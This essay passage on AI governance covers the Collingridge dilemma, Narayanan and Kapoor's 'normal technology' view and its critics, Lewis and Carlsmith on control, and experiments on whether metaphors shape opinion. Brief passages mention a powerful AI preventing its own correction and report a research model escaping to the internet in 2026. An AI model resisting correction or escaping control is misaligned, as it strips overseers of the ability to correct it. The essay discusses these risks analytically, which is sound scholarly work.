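Small steps help only if people learn from them in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let AI agents sign purchase contracts for companies without human approval. In the first year, a few hundred firms use agents to buy stationery. A ban would cost almost nothing, but nobody has evidence of any harm. Eight years later, agents place most wholesale orders, and economists find that the agents keep prices high by reacting to one another, although nobody told them to. By then, firms have dismissed their buyers and suppliers have closed their telephone lines.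 Going back would cost 40 billion, but keeping the high prices would cost more.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than giving up on control. The government could make each firm keep a few buyers and place a tenth of its orders by hand. Suppose this costs 4 billion over the eight years and cuts the cost of going back from 40 billion to 10 billion. If the agents have a 20% chance of proving harmful, the expected cost is 8 billion without the precaution (0.2 × 40) and 6 billion with it (4 + 0.2 × 10). If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is 4 billion without it and 5 billion with it. The precaution saves money on average only if the chance of harm is above about 13%. In the first year nobody knows whether the chance is 10% or 20%, so the government faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale.

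The dilemma describes a tendency that people sometimes escape. For example, governments removed lead from petrol after decades of use. With advanced AI, late correction could be impossible rather than just difficult, because a system that had gained enough power could prevent anyone from correcting it. That is a reason to act early, even though early action would still be poorly informed.

### Actions that escape the actor

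Hayek, Scott and Collingridge each point to an obstacle that better institutions might reduce. In an older line of thought, the difficulty lies in action itself. Winner called this a "countertradition to the dream of mastery" and traced it to the Athenian statesman Solon. Solon wrote that a person who tries to do well may fall into disaster for lack of foresight, while one who acts badly may get everything he asked for. The Stoic Epictetus concluded that people control little besides their own souls.

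Hannah Arendt gave the most developed version. In Winner's account, she held that every deed provokes reactions from other people, which set off further reactions, so its consequences have no limit. Its meaning becomes clear only when the chain has ended, which may take as long as humanity lasts. Arendt thought scientists were the true actors of the modern age, because they start processes whose outcome they cannot predict and know little of the political tradition that might teach them caution. An engineer who trains a new kind of mind fits this description better than a legislator who delays her. This line of thought therefore counts against building superintelligence at least as much as against steering it.

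Some of its members also say what to do about uncertainty. Machiavelli compared fortune to a river that floods the plain and tears down trees and buildings, but said people can build dykes while the weather is calm. Arendt thought that promises create "islands of certainty" in an uncertain future. People can do either without knowing where events are heading, though to build a dyke they have to guess how high the water will rise.

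### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend precautions similar to Machiavelli's dykes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They reject technological determinism and see no single decisive period through which someone must steer.

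Their prediction depends on the delay between inventing a method and changing how people live. Companies have to turn the method into products, and users have to reorganise their work around them. Electric generators made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs before they could benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics.

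Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In this scenario, an AI system with the wrong aims does enormous harm. They compare the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The true chance was always close to 0% or 100%, and further measurement resolved the uncertainty. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI in the same way. They distrust estimates of the probability of doom, which are not based on similar past events and often differ by factors of ten or more.

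Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover. They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. As an invented example, suppose a licensing office stops 95% of attempts to misuse a model for biological attacks, so 5% get through. If society relies instead on four separate defences, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, and each stops half the attempts that reach it, about 6% get through (0.5<sup>4</sup>). But if someone leaks the model, the office stops nothing, whereas if one of the four defences is lost, only 12.5% of attempts get through.

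Neither policy alone is good enough if one successful attempt would be fatal. Over 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets past the office and a 72% chance that at least one gets past the four defences. Using both reduces the chance to 6%, which seems to favour combining them. Narayanan and Kapoor support combining measures that help in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, but they think other measures conflict. Releasing open models gives more defenders access to AI but makes a dangerous system harder to contain. Central control makes containment easier but gives fewer defenders access and concentrates power. For now, they favour cautious steps toward openness while staying ready to change course.

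They also defend this choice on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The argument resembles Estlund's case against rule by experts, and it would apply even if the restrictions worked.

### Later statements and replies

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also found it hard to see a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track".

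In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. He accepted their argument that AI will affect jobs slowly, according to the reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. But he thought that dangerous abilities that surprise even a model's developers could justify extraordinary rules on what companies release.

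Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies instead of those who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Testing before release ranks low on this scale and can give defenders time to prepare. They point out that, for years, software has found security flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained because they had better access to their own systems. They expect rivals to match leading models within months, so nonproliferation would provide little extra time.

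In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption protects workers but not victims of attacks, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a factory before using AI to do harm. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which needs many agencies to cooperate and spend money. This weakens their comparison, because a government too clumsy to run one licensing office may also fail to protect thousands of hospitals, schools and power stations. Stephen Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the argument, summarises the contrast as one big intervention versus many little ones, but the little ones still need people to carry them out.

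Those who expect faster change dispute the prediction itself. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. An earlier version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any previous technology. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects to waiting because governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, and so have to begin before it exists. A promise to change policy later is of little use if the change takes five years and the warning comes one year ahead.

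Events in 2026 partly supported each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expected most risk to come from deploying AI rather than developing it, and expected badly behaved systems to fail in harmless settings first. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September was still a research model, which does not fit the claim about deployment well. But OpenAI found and repaired the flaws within days, as one would expect if such failures are engineering problems. The case does not show what would happen with a system that could hide its escape.

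Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, objects to the word "normal", which can make adoption seem settled. A school board that thinks of AI tutors as the next textbooks will ask which ones to buy and may never ask whether to buy any. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to make such choices, but calling AI "normal technology" does not encourage them to.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

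These doubts would disappear for a steerer who could foresee the results, but the writer C. S. Lewis feared such a person more than an incompetent one. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception, for instance, lets one generation decide whether the next will exist. Power over descendants does not accumulate, because each generation that shapes its heirs leaves them less to decide.

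Lewis imagined an age in which people could use eugenics and scientific education to make their descendants whatever they pleased. He called the few who would use this power the Conditioners. Later generations might have far better machines, but the Conditioners would already have decided what those generations would want to do with them. Lewis compared earlier teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper raising chicks.

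Lewis then asked what would guide the Conditioners. They could not appeal to conscience, since they would be deciding what conscience people should have. Once they had stepped outside traditional morality, which he called the *Tao*, they would have only their own impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would end up ruling humanity through them. This part of the argument is weaker, because someone who can redesign morality may still hold sincere moral beliefs. The point about power still holds, since even a kind Conditioner decides for everyone who comes after her.

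AI could give companies some of this power without anyone seeking it. Suppose most children learn from AI tutors whose makers trained them to praise ambition and discourage religious belief. Some pupils grow up to train the next tutors the same way, because they see nothing to change. A tutor that taught children to argue against it would be closer to Lewis's grown bird. The Choice Transition does not require a ruling few, but it would allow Conditioners of this kind.

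### Carlsmith on control and other minds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines similar fears from within the AI safety field in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek or share power. He starts from the "second species" argument that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than people, and that this is frightening. Carlsmith likes the argument but calls it far from airtight.

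Carlsmith describes an attitude he calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence. His main example is Yudkowsky, many of whose views he shares. Someone who trusts neither nature nor clever machines to produce good outcomes can easily conclude that only their own values should decide the future. Carlsmith observes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that this attitude can lead people to want extreme control over the universe. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans and the AIs both want such control but would use it differently.

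This mistrust is hard to limit to machines. If small differences in values lead to very different futures once someone pursues them with enormous power, a deep atheist has reason to distrust other people too. She may even distrust the person she will be after thirty more years of reflection. Followed to its conclusion, the argument against letting AI control the future applies to almost everybody.

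Carlsmith still sees a place for steering. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, he suggests that people can value good relations with those who want different things. They can respect boundaries, keep agreements and share resources. Someone with these values might let a harmless AI make paperclips on its own plot of land, even though she finds paperclips pointless, but she would stop it from taking her house. Carlsmith also rejects Lewis's claim that only a believer in objective morality can resist becoming a Conditioner. He argues that a person can oppose brainwashing simply because she cares that later people think for themselves.

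This is a good answer to the charge that steering must be tyrannical, but it is harder to apply to AI systems themselves. Developers choose an AI's values before it exists, much as Lewis's Conditioners choose those of their descendants. Leaving the system alone would not let it choose its own, because training gives it some dispositions whatever the developers intend. But they can avoid deceiving it, leave it able to question what it learned, or decide not to build it. How much they owe it depends on whether it has interests of its own, which respect for boundaries cannot settle.

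### Limits, options and institutions

A defender of steering can say that Lewis's fears apply only to its most ambitious kind. Governments might instead set limits, for example by agreeing never to build AI systems that obey one ruler regardless of the law. Hayek's objection is weak here, because recognising tyranny takes much less knowledge than designing a good society. Lewis's objection is weaker if later generations can repeal the limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. But an AI system built to enforce a limit for ever would bind later generations as firmly as any Conditioner. However, limits that people can leave may not hold. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

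Keeping options open is meant to bind later people even less. MacAskill's viatopia and *Radical Optionality* both have this aim. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build their capacity now because nobody knows what AI will be able to do. The policy needs modest foresight, but it has a downside, as the firms with idle buyers show. It also matters whose options stay open. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes advice from the research organisation RAND that the United States should spend money to preserve its "Freedom of Action" on the way to superintelligence. More freedom of action for Washington could mean less for everyone else, so this version addresses a strategist's worry about uncertainty much better than it addresses Lewis's objection.

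Stronger institutions come closest to his grown birds, since they help later people decide without deciding for them. Courts, elections and a free press also let people correct mistakes, which Collingridge would welcome. Yet institutions preserve their founders' choices. The US Constitution gives each state an equal vote in the Senate, which no state can lose without its own consent. California now has over sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. The reply works best for institutions that their members can reform, but those are also easier for a determined group to capture.

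### What takes over if nobody steers

Defenders of steering also reply that if nobody steered the future, drift and the plans of the most powerful companies would control it instead. If gradual disempowerment happened, later generations would have no more say than the subjects of a Conditioner, even though nobody had imposed their values on them.

This shows that declining to steer is a choice with consequences, but not that steering would go better. A clumsy attempt could leave the same forces in place and add a new authority to them. The "other forces" are also not all impersonal. Parents who refuse to choose their daughter's career leave it partly to advertisers, friends and luck, but they also leave much of it to her.

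The reply therefore succeeds when the likely alternative to steering would take away later people's power to choose, as extinction or permanent dictatorship would. It is much weaker when someone merely expects to dislike what later people choose. For example, a woman who fears that her great-grandchildren will stop reading novels can leave them a library, but she would not be justified in forcing them to read.

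## Experiments on whether metaphors change opinions

Critics of the race, bus and drifting boat metaphors assume that they influence what people want done about AI. The best-known experiments on whether metaphors change opinions are about crime.

### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on crime in Addison, an invented city. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other described it as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 a year. The students wrote what Addison should do to reduce crime, then underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most.

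The researchers had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast, to predict what each metaphor would lead readers to suggest. For the virus, people wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach better hygiene, and for the beast, they wanted a hunting party. The researchers therefore expected readers of the beast report to favour police and prisons, and readers of the virus report to favour schools and jobs. Two people who did not know which report each student had read sorted the students' answers into enforcement and reform. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group.

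Four more experiments, with Americans recruited online, tested when the effect appears.

| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Throughout the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Nowhere; people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading | 220 | 64% | 65% |
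| 4 | One word in the first sentence | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

In the last two experiments, people chose which of four subjects to investigate (schools, the economy, the police or prisons) instead of proposing a solution. Fewer people chose enforcement when they saw the whole list, but the gap between the beast and virus groups remained when the metaphor came first.

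The third experiment suggests that the word "beast" has to describe crime to change opinions, and that just thinking about beasts is not enough. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude from the fifth that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. The report that participants read mentioned weakened "defense systems", which might suggest an immune system to one reader and a fence to another. This conclusion is less certain than the basic effect because it depends on comparing two experiments with fewer than 100 people in each group.

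An 18-point gap means that at least 18 of every 100 readers would have answered differently after reading the other version. Hardly any of them knew the metaphor had affected their answer. Between 3% and 15% of readers named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

The paper's most striking claim is that the metaphor affected people's answers more than their political party did. In the second and fourth experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8 points. But the fourth experiment included only 28 Republicans, and Republicans gave the answer that fitted the metaphor they were given only 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 63% for Democrats and independents.

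### Adding "Crime is a problem"

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphors still influenced people's choices when they picked the best solutions from a list. The full list had five measures: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schools, more welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach.

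These experiments showed that people who read the beast metaphor responded differently from people who read the virus metaphor, but not how either group differed from people who read no metaphor. The beast might make people tougher on crime, the virus might make them softer, or both metaphors might make people tougher or softer, but to different degrees. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a third version of the report that began "Crime is a problem". They also tested reports without phrases such as "in good shape", which might keep readers thinking of either metaphor. Participants ranked the five measures and scored one point for each enforcement measure in their top two.

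The metaphor made no significant difference in any of four experiments, one with 253 Dutch people and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. In the largest, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to have a good chance.

Reading about crime at all did seem to affect people's answers. In the first two experiments, people ranked the measures before and after reading. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever version people read. If AI is similar, a newspaper's decision to report an accident may influence readers more than its choice between "race" and "drift". But the rise may have other causes. The first ranking was about the country's ten largest cities and the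 second was about one city with soaring crime, and some people may change an answer simply because a researcher asks twice.

### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the disagreement to one item on the list, neighbourhood watch, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), Americans rated it 59 in the earlier research and 37 in 2014. Their ratings of the other four measures had barely changed.

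The reply combined part of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one, for a total of 876 people who had read the original report with either "beast" or "virus" in it. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers, so the result depends on whether it counts as enforcement or reform. If it counts as reform, 34% of beast readers and 30% of virus readers chose enforcement, which fits the prediction that beast readers would favour enforcement more. If it counts as enforcement, virus readers chose enforcement more often than beast readers, the opposite of the prediction.

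Recent ratings are a sensible basis for sorting the answers, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky re-sorted them after the other team had published its result. The remaining gap, 34% against 30%, is also small. A simple test gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The effect is statistically significant (*p* = 0.041) in their model, which adjusts for characteristics such as party, age and sex.

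In another new experiment, the researchers avoided the sorting problem by offering 521 people only two measures, street patrols and better schools. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53% of those who read the virus metaphor, a difference that narrowly reached statistical significance. Party made a much larger difference, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols. In these later data, answers differed by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points between metaphors and by 10 to 20 between parties. The researchers' own follow-up therefore did not support the claim that a metaphor can outweigh party.

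They point out that they changed only one word, whereas politicians repeat and extend their metaphors, which could have a larger combined effect. That is plausible, but politicians also have opponents who use other metaphors.

The reply also disputes that "Crime is a problem" is a neutral version. On a 101-point scale of how serious each wording made crime sound, people rated "problem" 58, "virus" 78 and "beast" 80. They rated "horrific problem" 81, but thought it a much more ordinary way to talk about crime than either metaphor. Taking out a metaphor always changes something else too. Researchers can still show without a neutral version that the choice between "beast" and "virus" caused a difference, because people are randomly assigned to read one or the other. An editor deciding whether to write "beast" or "problem" would also learn something from Steen and colleagues' comparison of the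 two, even if "problem" isn't neutral.

### Political metaphors more generally

The meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of experiments from 2000 to 2017 that compared versions with and without a metaphor. This requirement excluded the original beast and virus experiments. On average, metaphors moved people's beliefs and attitudes in the direction they suggested.

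The effect was larger for metaphorical concepts than for metaphorical words. A journalist who writes that two candidates are "neck and neck" uses metaphorical words. One who reports only who is ahead in the polls, and by how much, uses the concept of a race without any racing terms. An article about AI could also avoid the word "race" and still cover only which company released its model first and how many months China is behind. Part of the larger effect may come from the information itself, because an article about who is ahead usually leaves out what the candidates propose.

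*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a 2017 literature review, found that critical discourse analysis, which examines real speeches and articles, typically reports larger shifts in opinion in the direction a metaphor suggests than studies that measure people's responses. The metaphors from real speeches and articles were also usually more negative and extreme. Real political language may therefore be more persuasive than the mild texts in many experiments, or analysts may overestimate its effect because they do not measure what readers think.

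### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025, *From tools to thieves*) asked people to supply their own metaphors for AI, whereas many experiments give people one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans through an online platform, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, and checked that the samples matched the national population on characteristics such as age, education and ethnicity. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage the use of chatbots, and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. The final dataset contained 11,790 metaphors.

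A language model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program grouped metaphors with similar meanings into 50 clusters. The researchers merged these by hand into 20. The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

Hardly any of the 20 groups resemble a journey. The closest is an unexplored realm, such as an ocean, a jungle or outer space, which accounted for 2% of the answers. People who chose it wrote about the potential for discovery rather than fear of the unknown. Respondents were describing how AI works, not what its arrival will be like for society, so the low figure doesn't show that Americans reject the image of a ship or a bus.

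Cheng and colleagues then scored each metaphor for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. To measure humanness, for example, they used a language model to test whether "He is a teacher" was a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher or a friend and less often to a computer.

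Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and how much people already used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use it. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent trusted it more, as did those who compared it to a god or a brain, while those who called it a thief trusted it less.

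These are correlations. An illustrator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts the companies that trained it on her drawings, and the word may not have changed her opinion. Calling AI a wise old friend may simply be a way of saying that one trusts it. Cheng and colleagues say that their data, which come from different people each month, cannot show whether metaphors change behaviour.

*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2020 experiment by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, in which participants used a conversational AI system that the researchers had described with metaphors of varying warmth and competence. People were less willing to adopt the system when the metaphor suggested greater competence, the opposite of the pattern in the survey. They cooperated more and talked longer with a system described as warm, but warmth had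 no significant effect on their willingness to adopt it. The competence result may arise because people who expect an expert are easily disappointed, while people who expect a beginner can be pleasantly surprised. In the survey, people instead chose metaphors to fit what they already thought of AI.

Matthijs Maas argues in *AI is Like…* that metaphors can also affect the law. They can do this without changing public opinion. Courts, for instance, often have to decide which familiar thing a new technology resembles. In 1997 the US Supreme Court refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, which the government had more power to regulate than print, and struck down a ban on sending indecent material to children online. A survey of newspaper readers could not have detected the effect of that comparison. Courts may face a similar choice over whether a chatbot's harmful advice is more like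 a faulty product or a bad book.

### A test of steering, drifting and navigating

Neither the crime experiments nor the two AI studies compare steering, drifting and navigating. An experiment that did could begin with the literal case, as the crime research did, by asking one group what a crew should do if it is steering toward a port, drifting toward a coast or navigating a reef. If most people say that someone must take the wheel of the drifting boat, researchers would predict that "drifting" increases support for a new authority over AI. If most say that the boat near the reef should slow down and measure the depth, they would predict that "navigating" increases support for testing and waiting periods.

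In the main experiment, everyone would read the same paragraph about AI companies, possible benefits and possible accidents. Only the first sentence would vary.

| Version | First sentence |
|---|---|
| Steering | Humanity is steering toward advanced AI. |
| Drifting | Humanity is drifting toward advanced AI. |
| Navigating | Humanity is navigating toward advanced AI. |
| Plain, naming who acts | Companies are developing advanced AI. |
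| Plain, naming nobody | AI systems are becoming more capable. |

"Humanity is moving toward advanced AI" still describes a journey, so it would not work as a plain version. Naming the companies avoids the metaphor but tells readers who is responsible, which might itself change their answers. Researchers could measure that effect by using two plain versions, one that names the companies and one that doesn't. A separate group would rate how alarming each sentence sounds, since "drifting" probably sounds worse than "steering".

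Participants would first write what, if anything, governments should do, to test whether those who read about steering are less likely to think of stopping. They would then choose from a randomly ordered list that includes safety tests, a waiting period, a complete halt and no new rules. The dispute over neighbourhood watch is a reason to have other people classify these measures in the same month, and to publish the scoring rules before collecting any answers.

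The experiment would need about 106 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gap like the one between 74% and 56%. To have the same chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 50%, which is closer to the later crime results, it would need about 1,560 people per version, or 7,800 for all five. Comparing every pair of versions would take more people, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

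Amodei's sentence about the bus combines a metaphor with a factual claim, that AI development can't be stopped, so researchers would need to test the effect of each separately. One group could read that we can't stop the bus but can steer it, a second that nobody can stop AI development but people can influence its direction, and a third neither sentence. A difference between the first two groups would be due to the metaphor. If both were less willing than the third to support a halt, the likely reason would be that they believed the claim that AI can't be stopped, and researchers could ask them whether they did.
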